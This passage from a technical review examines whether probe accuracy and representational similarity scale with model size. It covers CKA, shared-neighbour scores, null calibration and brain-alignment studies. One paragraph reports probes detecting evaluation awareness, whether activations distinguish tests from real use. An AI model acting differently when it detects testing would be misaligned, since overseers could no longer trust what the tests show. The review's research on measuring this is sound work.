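| 70M | 0.551 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 |
| 1.4B | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.028 |
| 6.9B | 0.857 | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.081 |
| 12B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 |

Probe accuracy is lower at 12B than at 70M. Tamoyan and colleagues instead plotted the gain over the baseline (last column), which rises at every step, and concluded that larger models develop more robust representations. The gain rises because the baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing "forgotten", falls. Small models fail to recall most of the facts, so this guess is right about 82% of the time for the 70M model. It is right only 67% of the time for the 12B model, which recalls more.

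AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common each class is, improves greatly up to 1.4B and then plateaus. The differences among the three larger models are well within the reported standard deviations of about 0.05. The corresponding probe errors of 0.449, 0.158, 0.143 and 0.154 don't follow a power law either. In Google's Gemma 2 family, AUROC rises from 0.896 to 0.903 between 2B and 9B, while the gain over baseline falls from 0.311 to 0.265.

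This comparison is also difficult because each model's own predictions determine which facts count as known, so the labels differ between models. Wu and Wei's statements have the same labels for every model, which makes their size comparison much easier to interpret.

A continuous score doesn't make every trend smooth. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored models' answers to two sets of exam questions, using the probability assigned to the correct answer and a squared-error score. Performance still improved abruptly once training loss fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and cites sharp transitions in internal representations within single training runs.

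### Variables that do not follow the pattern

Evaluation awareness, meaning here whether a model's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use, is the clearest case of a claimed power law that weakened when a later study tested more sizes. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) pooled 15 models from four families and reported a power law in model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compared sizes within families. For Qwen2.5, the best AUROC at any layer was 0.711 at 0.5B, 0.791 at 1.5B, 0.792 at 3B, 0.690 at 7B, 0.754 at 14B and 0.730 at 32B. In Gemma 2, larger models scored lower: the 2B model reached 0.756, the 9B model 0.660 and the 27B model only 0.586.

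Manek built each probe from only 203 pairs of prompts. If Wu and Wei's label law applies here, a shortage of labels should hurt small models most, so it wouldn't explain why the score falls as models get larger. The score might fall because Manek took the probe's direction from activations at a single answer token but applied it to the average over all the tokens in a prompt, which could work better in some models than in others. The results are good evidence against a universal law for this probe, but weaker evidence that larger models really encode the distinction less well.

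For spelling, the trend depends on which token the probe reads. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models from 0.6B to 14B parameters for properties such as a word's last letter. When the probes read the word's own tokens in a sentence that didn't ask about spelling, accuracy above what simple cues such as word length allow had no reliable relationship with model size. Accuracy rose with size when the prompt asked for the last letter and the probes read the token just before the answer (its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.73).

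The increase from asking the question appeared only in the later layers. In Qwen3-0.6B, the last letter was harder to decode at the answer position than from the word itself (0.257 against 0.307 above the simple cues), while in the 14B model Phi-4 it was easier (0.434 against 0.344). Larger models don't seem to store spelling in a form that is easier to decode, but they use it more when a prompt requires it. Acharya and colleagues warn that 16 related models are not independent samples. This caveat applies to every trend in this section that pools model families.

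Other variables may become decodable at a certain model size instead of improving gradually. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) probed Pythia models for which task a prompt had assigned to which name. The probes were near chance at 160M and 410M, but 65% to 71% accurate from 1B up. A curve fitted to the two small models would not have predicted this rise.

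There is therefore good evidence that probe error falls smoothly and predictably only for Wu and Wei's six tasks, in base models of one family, with enough labels for the probe to approach its error floor. Qwen2.5 is the only family tested over the full range from 0.5B to 72B. In the other four, the largest model is 4 to 12 times the size of the smallest. Probe scores for place and time also rise with model size, but nobody appears to have tested whether they can be extrapolated.

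## What is the evidence that stronger models represent things more alike?

Stronger vision models are more alike than weaker ones in which images they represent as similar, and stronger language models match vision models more closely in which inputs they represent as similar. Huh and colleagues reported both trends in 2024 as evidence for their Platonic Representation Hypothesis. But the match between vision and language models is low in absolute terms, and most of the evidence links similarity to performance rather than model size.

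### From stitched networks to a hypothesis

One way to compare two networks is to join them. Stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, feeds the output of network B's first layers into the later layers of network A through a small trainable layer, and leaves everything else fixed. If $r$ is the output of B's first layers and $A_{>\ell}$ is the part of A after layer $\ell$, the stitching penalty is

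$$\min_s \mathcal{L}(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r) - \mathcal{L}(A),$$

where $s$ is the connecting layer and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on some task. A penalty near zero means that A can work with B's representation. A negative penalty means that B's first layers serve A better than its own.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching to choose between two extreme views. In the "snowflakes" view, every well-trained network has different internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" view, all successful networks learn roughly the same ones, like Tolstoy's happy families. Stitching lowered accuracy by at most 3 points for image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and by at most 5 points for networks trained with and without human labels. Layers from a network with more data, more width or longer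 training improved a weaker network. CKA was inconsistent on the same kinds of comparison, ranging from 0.35 to 0.9 for networks trained with and without labels. It is also symmetric, so it can't show which of two differing networks is better.

However, Kornblith and colleagues had already found a trend with size using CKA. They trained image classifiers of different widths from different random initial weights, and the wider networks were more similar to each other. As width increased, CKA approached 1 in the early layers first. But networks were generally closer to others of their own width than to the widest network. We would expect the opposite if narrow networks were noisy copies of a representation that the widest network held more exactly, so some of the similarity seems to come from being the same size.

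### Stronger vision models agree more with each other

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 19 image-classification tasks. They fitted linear probes to each model and counted a task as solved if the model reached 80% of the best score among the 78. They then grouped the models by performance and averaged the mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, using 1,000 photographs and $k=10$. Models in the stronger groups had more similar representations than models in the weaker groups.

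The groups probably differ in more than strength. Of the 78 models, 61 are ResNets, an older convolutional design, most of them trained on different image collections, some synthetic. The other 17 are vision transformers trained with only a few recipes. If the transformers fill the strongest groups, as seems likely, some of their similarity could come from shared architecture and data. The experiment is good evidence that competent vision models in current use resemble each other, but weaker evidence that they do so because they are competent.

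### Language models compared with vision models

The second experiment is more surprising, because the models share no training data. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, again with $k=10$. They averaged each caption's activations over its tokens (the last token alone gave no strong signal) and reported the best score over all pairs of layers.

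The similarity between vision and language models' representations rose roughly linearly with language-modelling performance, and was also higher for better vision models. It also depended on training data. CLIP, a vision model trained on images paired with text, had representations more similar to those of language models than the purely visual models did, and this difference shrank after further training on image classification.

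The highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, which means the best-matched models share an average of 1.6 of an input's 10 nearest neighbours. Two unrelated networks would share about 0.1 neighbours, since each would pick 10 of the 1,023 other inputs at random. The agreement is far above chance, although choosing the best pair of layers raises the chance level. Gröger and colleagues correct for this with null calibration.

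The trend also appears mainly among close neighbours. Huh and colleagues tested a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's $k$ nearest neighbours in both networks. When $k$ covers the whole sample, this is ordinary CKA. The trend was inconclusive in that case but became clearer as $k$ decreased.

### One benchmark rises steadily and another jumps

Language models whose representations were more similar to those of the vision model DINOv2 also scored higher on two benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, scores rose linearly with similarity. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores stayed low for weaker models and then rose sharply.

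An ability can be hard to predict even when a smooth internal measure tracks it. Extending a straight line from weaker models to stronger ones would have worked for HellaSwag but not for GSM8K. Suppose models with similarities of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 solved 2%, 3% and 4% of the GSM8K problems. A straight line would predict 6% at a similarity of 0.14, even if the real score were 50%. A curve with a threshold could fit the jump, but the threshold would be hard to locate until some models had passed it.

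The HellaSwag result may also add little information beyond loss, since similarity tracks loss. Huh and colleagues did not test whether similarity predicts benchmark scores among models with equal loss.

### Three possible causes

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why networks might converge. First, each task constrains the representation, so fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few. Second, if there is one best representation, two large networks are both likely to come close to it, while two small ones may fall short of it in different ways. Third, training may favour simple solutions more strongly as networks grow. Without this preference, larger networks would be less alike, because they can fit the same data in more ways.

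If the range of training tasks makes models more alike, enlarging a network without broadening its training should change similarity little. If capacity or simplicity is the cause, similarity should rise with parameter count even on fixed data. The comparison of 78 vision models cannot separate these three causes, because architecture, data and training objective all varied together. Bansal and colleagues varied data and width separately and found that increasing either improved the stitched network, but they measured how useful a representation is, not whether different kinds of model converge.

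The capacity explanation also assumes that different training objectives have similar best solutions. That is close to what the hypothesis is supposed to establish.

### The argument from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also argue mathematically for a particular endpoint. They imagine a world of separate events, each observed as an image, a sentence or some other signal. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations and learns to distinguish genuine pairs, which occurred close together in time, from pairs drawn at random. If a share $p$ of the pairs are genuine, the best possible score for a pair is the logarithm of the odds that it is genuine:

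$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{p\,P(x_a,x_b)}{(1-p)\,P(x_a)P(x_b)} = K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(x_a,x_b) + c .$$

Here $f$ gives the learner's representation, $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur together, and $c$ is a constant. $K_{\mathrm{PMI}}$ is their pointwise mutual information, which Karkada and colleagues also used to explain why word vectors contain coordinates. If two observations each make up 1% of the total, and 0.04% of genuine pairs consist of those two, they occur together four times as often as chance predicts, so their pointwise mutual information is $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

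The next step is to assume that observations correspond one-to-one with events. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the two sentences describing those events. An image learner and a text learner therefore arrive at the same table of inner products, apart from a constant.

Colours provide some support. Huh and colleagues measured how often colours appear within four pixels of each other in photographs, and separately took language models' representations of 20 colour words. Both roughly reproduced the layout of a standard map of human colour perception. However, colours are a favourable case, because a colour word corresponds to a visible colour much more closely than a caption does to a photograph. Many captions can fit one photograph, and vice versa, so the one-to-one assumption fails for the paired data in the main experiment.

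The proof also needs a condition on the world, because inner products cannot reproduce every possible table of numbers. Huh and colleagues prove that it is enough if different events never occur together more often than chance and all pairs of different events occur together at nearly the same rate. For 1,000 equally common events that occur together at half the chance rate, their formula implies that the rate could vary by only about 0.7% from one pair to another. A cat would be almost exactly as closely related to a dog as to a car. Huh and colleagues call the condition "somewhat strict" and expect that it can be relaxed, since convergence does not require an exact match.

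Even if the assumptions held, the argument would not predict how similarity changes with scale. It describes the endpoint for a learner with enough data and successful optimisation, and does not involve model size. If we also assume that larger models get closer to this endpoint, they must eventually become similar, because two models within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. But they could become less similar along the way, for example if they began with the same errors and corrected different ones first.

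Huh and colleagues' idealised learners should have a CKA of 1, because their tables of inner products differ only by a constant, which centring removes. Yet CKA showed much less of a trend than shared neighbours did. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders criteria for agreement from strongest to weakest. In this ordering, the idealised learners meet the strongest criterion, agreement on all distances, but the evidence comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the weakest.

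You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tested the difference directly on vision and language models. They gave each shared neighbour a weight

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d_X - \log d_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are its rescaled distances in the two networks and a smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement. The plain count of shared neighbours rose with model capacity even after null calibration, but the trend flattened as $\tau$ decreased. Some flattening is built into the formula. At $\tau=0.01$, a 10% difference in distance reduces a neighbour's weight to less than a ten-thousandth, which leaves the score little room to rise. The safest reading is that stronger models agree more about which inputs are related, with much less evidence that they agree about how closely.

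### Information that one kind of data lacks

Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or reflects major differences between the models. Shi and colleagues show that the score also depends on sample size, because a larger sample makes the ten nearest neighbours closer and harder to match.

Huh and colleagues suggest that similarity is also limited by the information the two signals share and by each model's capacity. A sentence cannot convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and a picture cannot easily express a belief in freedom of speech. The researchers tested the effect of shared information by having a language model shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths. Longer captions produced higher similarity between language and vision models.

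If the limit exists, the linear trend between similarity and language-modelling performance must bend at some unknown similarity below 1, which limits how far it can be extrapolated. The caption test also shows that a score can rise without any change in the models, so scores from different datasets should not be plotted on one curve.

Huh and colleagues add that robotics has not shown the same convergence, and that specialised systems may never converge because a narrow task can have its own shortcuts. Researchers' shared habits could also make models similar, for instance if they favour designs that suit available hardware or imitate human reasoning.

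### Models that predict the effects of actions

A world model here is a network that predicts what will happen next in an environment after a given action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained world models for five simulated tasks, including navigating a maze and moving a rope. Each world model received images through a different fixed vision model. The vision models were four sizes of DINOv2, two other transformers (SigLIP and MAE), and a ResNet.

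They measured each predictor's neighbour overlap with a reference, the fully trained predictor built on the smallest DINOv2. Over ten rounds of training, overlap rose on most tasks for the SigLIP and MAE predictors but stayed low for the ResNet predictor. After one round, most of the predictors overlapped less with the reference than their vision models did, and then they recovered. The later rise is therefore not just similarity inherited from the vision models. Between rounds 20 and 50, however, overlap rose, fell or levelled off depending on the model and task.

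This trend is over training, not model size, and comparing sizes gives little evidence that similarity is linked to capability. In the simplest maze, the predictor with the smallest DINOv2 succeeded every time, while those with the three larger versions succeeded 72% to 74% of the time. On two other tasks, success did not steadily rise or fall with size. Li and colleagues describe similarity as partly independent of planning skill.

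Their stitching tests also show that similar neighbourhoods do not guarantee interchangeable parts. On a task that involves getting past a wall, the first three layers of the DINOv2 predictor followed by the last three of the SigLIP predictor succeeded 62% of the time. The first layers of the MAE predictor followed by the last layers of the DINOv2 predictor succeeded only 2% of the time, although the MAE predictor alone succeeded 56% of the time and the DINOv2 predictor alone 90%.

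### Comparisons with recordings of the brain

If networks converge on a model of reality, and brains have one too, better networks should also be more like brains. The cleanest test of the effect of model size is in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, by Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025). They trained vision models of four sizes on the same 1.7 billion images. They then used each model's activations on a set of pictures to predict, with ridge regression, the brain activity of people viewing the same pictures. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity, averaged over the brain locations studied.

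| Model | Parameters | Brain score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21M | 0.096 |
| Base | 86M | 0.101 |
| Large | 300M | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1B | 0.107 |

The score rises with each increase in model size, but a 52-fold increase in parameters adds only 0.011, and the last increase adds less than the first. Some of this gain could come from wider models giving the regression more inputs. Training has a much larger effect. In a separate analysis of a 7B model, the score rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it, and half of that gain came in the first 2% of training.

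Similarity to the brain correlates more strongly with performance across models that differ in many ways. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used CKA to compare 630 models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. For 36 language models between 0.5B and 72B parameters, similarity correlated at 0.89 with a composite of benchmark scores. For 594 vision models, it correlated at 0.53 with image-classification accuracy. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) reports that vision models that match the brain better also match each other better and generalise better.

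Shen and colleagues also found that brain similarity rose before benchmark performance during training, and suggest that it may be a necessary step towards higher capability. The order alone doesn't establish this, because anything that improves early in training, including loss, will come before a benchmark score that improves late. Shen and colleagues also found that a logarithmic curve, with diminishing returns, fitted the language models slightly better than a straight line ($R^2$ of 0.80 against 0.78). With only 36 models, that difference is too small to show which shape is correct.

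Larger controlled studies of vision do find a plateau. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) covers more than 600 models trained under the same conditions. The models' similarity to primate brain recordings levelled off with scale, while their behaviour continued to become more like that of primates. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports the same levelling-off with more training compute and data, across eight datasets of recordings from electrodes, brain scanners or sensors on the head. The largest gains came from using more brain data to fit the mapping from model to brain, which changes the measurement rather than the model. A similarity score that levels off while behaviour still improves is least informative about the strongest models, which are the ones a forecaster cares about.

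For language, *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scan studies and concluded that larger and better models generally match the brain more closely. One of those studies found that the match improves with the logarithm of model size, and another found that training on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, is enough for a nearly maximal match. The strongest evidence against an effect of size comes from Lin and colleagues, who compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width. When they counted only what training had added, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. This single study does not outweigh the rest, but its comparison with untrained models is the most important control for testing whether size improves the match.

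*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) separated size from quality in 14 models trained on EEG, recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. It measured quality with a probe score, the average held-out $R^2$ for predicting standard signal features, such as power in different frequency bands. Within families, models with higher probe scores agreed more with models from other families, on both neighbour overlap and CKA. Parameter count did not consistently order the models. The link between probe score and agreement is partly expected, since models that encode the same signal features well should group similar moments together.

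Waehner and colleagues also compared the EEG models with vision models shown the television series the participants had watched. For one EEG family, neighbour overlap with DINOv2 rose with model size. But it rose about as much when they shifted one recording in time so that the brain activity and the pictures no longer matched. Apparently, the larger models were more sensitive to how slowly both signals change, but represented what was on the screen no more like DINOv2 than the smaller ones did.

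## How much of the rise in similarity comes from wider and deeper networks?

Width and depth account for much of the rise in similarity measured with CKA, but almost none of the rise measured by counting shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues found this by working out how unrelated networks would score on each measure. Larger models usually have wider activations and more layers, and either can raise a similarity score even if their representations are no more alike.

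### Wider activations score higher by chance

Suppose two networks of width $d$ process the same $n$ inputs, but their activations are independent random noise in which every number has mean 0 and variance 1. Let $C_{ab}$ be the covariance, across the inputs, between neuron $a$ in one network and neuron $b$ in the other. The true covariance is zero. In a finite sample it lands slightly above or below zero, and its square averages $1/(n-1)$. The numerator of linear CKA adds up these squares over all $d^2$ pairs of neurons, so the positive and negative errors cannot cancel:

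$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{a,b} C_{ab}^2 = \frac{d^2}{n-1}.$$

With 1,024 inputs and a width of 1,024, the squares average only about 0.001, but there are more than a million of them, so they sum to about 1,025.

The denominator is the same kind of sum computed within each network. There, each neuron's variance contributes about 1, and chance covariances add to the total. For normally distributed noise the expected sum is $d + d(d+1)/(n-1)$. Dividing one expectation by the other gives

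$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d^2/(n-1)}{d + d(d+1)/(n-1)} = \frac{d}{n+d} = \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{d}{n}.$$

Two unrelated networks in the example would therefore score about 0.5. In Gröger and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models, $r$ ranges from 0.19 to 8, so the formula gives chance scores from 0.16 to 0.89.

This idealised calculation exaggerates the problem for these models. Only the largest language model reaches $r=8$, and the widest vision model has 1,536 numbers per activation. When the widths differ, the chance score is roughly the geometric mean of the two values of $r/(1+r)$. For comparisons with that vision model, the chance score would rise from 0.55 for a language model of width 1,024 to 0.73 for one of width 8,192, so pure noise would still produce a substantial upward trend.

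Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others. Shi and colleagues show that the exact average CKA over all possible shufflings of the inputs is $\sqrt{p_X p_Y}/(n-1)$, where $p_X$ and $p_Y$ are the two layers' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions over which their variance spreads. Extra width therefore raises this average only to the extent that the network spreads its variance over the new directions. Noise of width 8,192 on 1,024 inputs has an effective dimension of about 909, which reproduces the 0.89. Two layers of the same width with an effective dimension of 50 would average only 0.05.

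The artefact appears in real data. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at pictures. When the researchers shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one, CKA barely fell for brain scans and didn't fall at all for magnetic recordings. It still rose from layer to layer, as it did with the correct pairing.

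Greater width also inflates the CKA of networks that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in a simple model with a shared signal, CKA approaches 1 as width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed, whatever the true similarity. Extending the noise calculation to a true CKA of 0.25 gives a measured value of about 0.37 at $r=0.19$ and 0.92 at $r=8$, where unrelated networks score 0.89.

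The neighbour score's chance level does not depend on width. It is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs. RSA's chance level also stayed near zero at every width in Gröger and colleagues' simulations, even though RSA compares all pairs of inputs.

A debiased version of CKA corrects the problem by leaving out each input's similarity to itself, and averages zero for unrelated networks. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise or shuffling the inputs raised ordinary CKA but not the debiased version. However, width can still affect debiased CKA, which depends on the number of neurons when the activations are not random, according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025).

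### Deeper networks offer more chances of a high score

Huh and colleagues reported the best score over all pairs of layers, because nobody knows in advance which layers of two models should match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while a 40-layer network and an 80-layer one have 3,200. Comparing more pairs raises the best score expected by chance. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 3,200 about 3.4. The real increase is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

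Taking the best of many pairs hardly raises the neighbour score by chance. With 1,024 inputs, chance scores have a standard deviation of about 0.001, assuming the overlaps for different inputs are independent. The best of 3,200 pairs would then score about 0.013 by chance, compared with 0.010 for a single pair. The highest score Huh and colleagues measured was 0.16.

Searching over many layers can inflate CKA more, because its chance level differs from layer to layer. The search can select the layers with the highest effective dimension, where even unrelated activations score well, so depth adds to the effect of width. Gröger and colleagues also generated pairs of pure-noise networks with between 2 and 128 layers. The best CKA rose with the number of layers, even when they corrected each layer pair separately before picking the best.

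### Null calibration, step by step

Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to put shuffled data through the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score, $T$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that each image goes with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all of that network's layers.
3. Recompute the similarity of every pair of layers and again keep the highest score.
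4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with several hundred different shuffles. Pool the resulting maxima with $T$, and find the threshold $c$ that about 5% of the pool exceeds.
5. Rescale the original score, so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$T_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

Shuffling removes the correspondence between the two networks but leaves each network's geometry intact, including its width and effective dimension. Neighbouring layers produce similar chance scores, and using the same shuffle for all layers preserves that similarity. Separate shuffles would make the scores look independent and set the threshold too high.

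In a made-up example, two small networks have two layers each. Their four layer pairs have CKA scores of 0.31, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.42, so the maximum is $T=0.42$. The first shuffle gives 0.26, 0.27, 0.29 and 0.30, with a maximum of 0.30. The maxima from all 19 shuffles range from 0.28 to 0.32. In the pool of 20 values, only the original 0.42 exceeds 0.32, so the threshold is 0.32 and the calibrated score is $0.10/0.68 \approx 0.15$. The table compares these networks with a larger pair and adds the neighbour score for both pairs.

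| Score | Pair of networks | Best score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | small | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| CKA | large | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Shared neighbours | small | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.09 |
| Shared neighbours | large | 0.14 | 0.013 | 0.13 |

The larger pair has higher CKA than the smaller pair before calibration but lower CKA after it, because its threshold rose faster than its score. The order of the pairs by neighbour score stays the same after calibration because both pairs have the same threshold.

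### Which trends survive

Gröger and colleagues applied this procedure to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, using the same captioned images as Huh and colleagues. For each similarity score, they computed its correlation with the language models' capability ranking before and after calibration. Procrustes distance, one of the scores in the table, rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch.

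| Score | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from only 48 of the pairs, those with DINOv2 models, because the calculation is expensive.

The result for the neighbour score is clear and matches the small chance levels calculated above. Gröger and colleagues say the trend in linear CKA "largely disappears", which is a little strong. Calibration lowers the correlation between capability ranking and score from 0.86 to 0.45, so the ranking still accounts for 20% of the variance in scores, down from 74%. All 204 pairs also scored significantly above chance on CKA. Vision and language models therefore share some large-scale structure, and calibration casts doubt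 only on whether they share more of it as they improve.

The debiased CKA figure is the least secure in the table. This score already averages zero under shuffling, and by Shi and colleagues' formula its chance values have a standard deviation of only about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs, so calibration should hardly change it. When Shi and colleagues measured the trend within four families of language models, calibration moved it by 0.06 or less. It is unclear why the trend fell so much in Gröger and colleagues' study. RSA would have been a useful check because it covers all pairs of inputs and its chance level doesn't rise with width, but their comparison of trends leaves it out.

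They found the same contrast between CKA and shared neighbours when they replaced the images with 1,024 videos. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with model capacity. The neighbour score rose with language-model capability for the two larger video models, but smaller video models seemed to limit the score regardless of the language model.

### Does calibrating the best layer remove too much?

Shi and colleagues argue that the CKA trend may disappear because of the calibration itself. The layer pair with the highest chance score tends to set the threshold, and it may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose one pair scores 0.50, with a chance score of 0.20, and another scores 0.45, with a chance score of 0.40. The threshold will be close to 0.40, so the best score of 0.50 becomes about 0.17 after calibration. Calibrating the first pair on its own would give about 0.38. If larger models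 contain a few layers with very high effective dimension, those layers can lower the calibrated score even when the best-matching pair doesn't include them.

The effect differed greatly between families. These are average rank correlations between CKA and language-model size.

| Language-model family | Sizes | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56B to 7.1B | 0.89 | −0.02 |
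| LLaMA | 7B to 30B | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3B to 13B | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70M to 6.9B | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the score before calibration rose by 0.024 for each doubling of model size and the threshold by only 0.006, so similarity still increased with size after calibration. In the other three families, the threshold grew at least as fast as the score. Shi and colleagues had predicted the thresholds for three of the four families from the features of single models, without comparing any two, which is good evidence that they have identified what drives the threshold.

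Shi and colleagues also calibrated CKA at a fixed depth, either halfway through the network or at the last layer, and the trend kept its sign in all four families. Calibration at a fixed depth still corrects for width, so width alone cannot explain the whole CKA trend. But the families contain few model sizes. LLaMA and OpenLLaMA have three each in this test, so even a perfect ordering has a one-in-six probability of arising by chance. They also expected the LLaMA trend to survive if they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, but it reversed again, to −0.88. This evidence supports little more than their conclusion that large-scale convergence "remains open".

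How researchers prepare the activations can matter as much as calibration. Huh and colleagues' procedure limits extreme values in the activations and then scales each activation to the same length. Shi and colleagues repeated the BLOOMZ comparison at mid depth with the scaling but without the limit on extreme values. The CKA trend went from 0.70 to −1.00, and the neighbour trend from 0.84 to −0.92. This is one family at one depth, but it shows that a trend can survive calibration and still depend on this preparation. For forecasting, this result casts more doubt on the neighbour score than anything in the calibration study does.

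### Which inputs are related, and how closely

CKA and shared-neighbour scores differ in two ways at once: whether they cover all pairs of inputs or only close ones, and whether they depend on how close the inputs are. You et al. separated these differences with four scores, two local and two global. One score of each kind depends only on which inputs are related, and the other also requires the distances to agree.

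Their global counterpart to shared neighbours is a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length. To build it, sort all possible links from shortest to longest and add each one unless its two ends are already connected. For $n$ inputs the tree has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common:

$$S = \frac{|T_X \cap T_Y|}{n-1}.$$

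In the earlier example of five words on a line, both networks place the words in the order cat, dog, horse, car, bus, so both trees link each word to the next one. The score is 1, even though the second network moves the horse towards the vehicles and the neighbour score is only 0.8. For unrelated networks the expected score is $2/n$ regardless of width, or about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs.

After calibration, tree overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs of vision and language models, and it rose with model size much as the neighbour score did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the pairs. You et al. conclude that the models converge on which inputs are related, and that this convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

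They then weighted each shared neighbour or tree link by how well its two distances agree, using the parameter $\tau$ introduced earlier. With a smaller $\tau$, the distances must agree more closely to get the same weight. The second column below, calculated from their formula, gives the weight of a tree link whose distances differ by 10%. In the other columns, the first number is for shared neighbours and the second is for tree links.

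| Agreement required | Weight at a 10% difference | Share of calibrated score kept | Rank correlation with language-model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100%, 100% | 0.913, 0.770 |
| $\tau=1$ | 0.91 | 86%, 83% | 0.735, 0.645 |
| $\tau=0.1$ | 0.39 | 39%, 35% | 0.376, 0.388 |
| $\tau=0.01$ | 0.00007 | 5.8%, 5.5% | 0.269, 0.353 |
| $\tau=0.0001$ | 0 | 0.1%, 0.2% | 0.293, 0.128 |

The local and global scores fall almost together, so the scale of the comparison matters less than whether it includes distances. Part of the fall is by construction, as noted earlier. The rank correlation in the last column is better evidence, because it would not change if a stricter $\tau$ shrank every score by the same factor. But very small scores are noisier, and noise also weakens a correlation.

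The disagreement about distances is moderate. If all shared neighbours had the same mismatch, the 86% at $\tau=1$ would correspond to distances that differ by about 17%, and the 39% at $\tau=0.1$ to about 10%. A 10% difference matters more when distances vary little. In high-dimensional activations, most inputs can be nearly the same distance apart, in which case a 10% difference could reorder many of them.

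Gröger and colleagues had also tested local distances, with a form of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs, and found no agreement above chance. That test was too strict to be informative, and the gradual weighting used by You and colleagues is better. At Gröger and colleagues' smallest setting, and with activations scaled to length 1, two inputs at a distance of 0.5 would get a weight of about four in a million. Nearly every pair then counts as unrelated in both networks, which explains why the scores were close to 1 before calibration and close to 0 after.

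Gröger and colleagues suggest that different training methods produce different scales of distance but keep the order of neighbours. If so, for any two networks, a single rising curve should convert distances in one into distances in the other. Shi and colleagues fitted such curves to 136 pairs of vision and language models. The best curve explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line, so most of the disagreement is scatter from one pair of inputs to another rather than a difference in scale.

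Shi and colleagues also question how much global structure the spanning tree captures. The tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and in their measurements such links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. Tree overlap therefore closely matches neighbour overlap largely because of how the tree is built. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, agreed more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, which supports shared structure beyond nearest neighbours. However, they could not establish that this agreement rises with model size.

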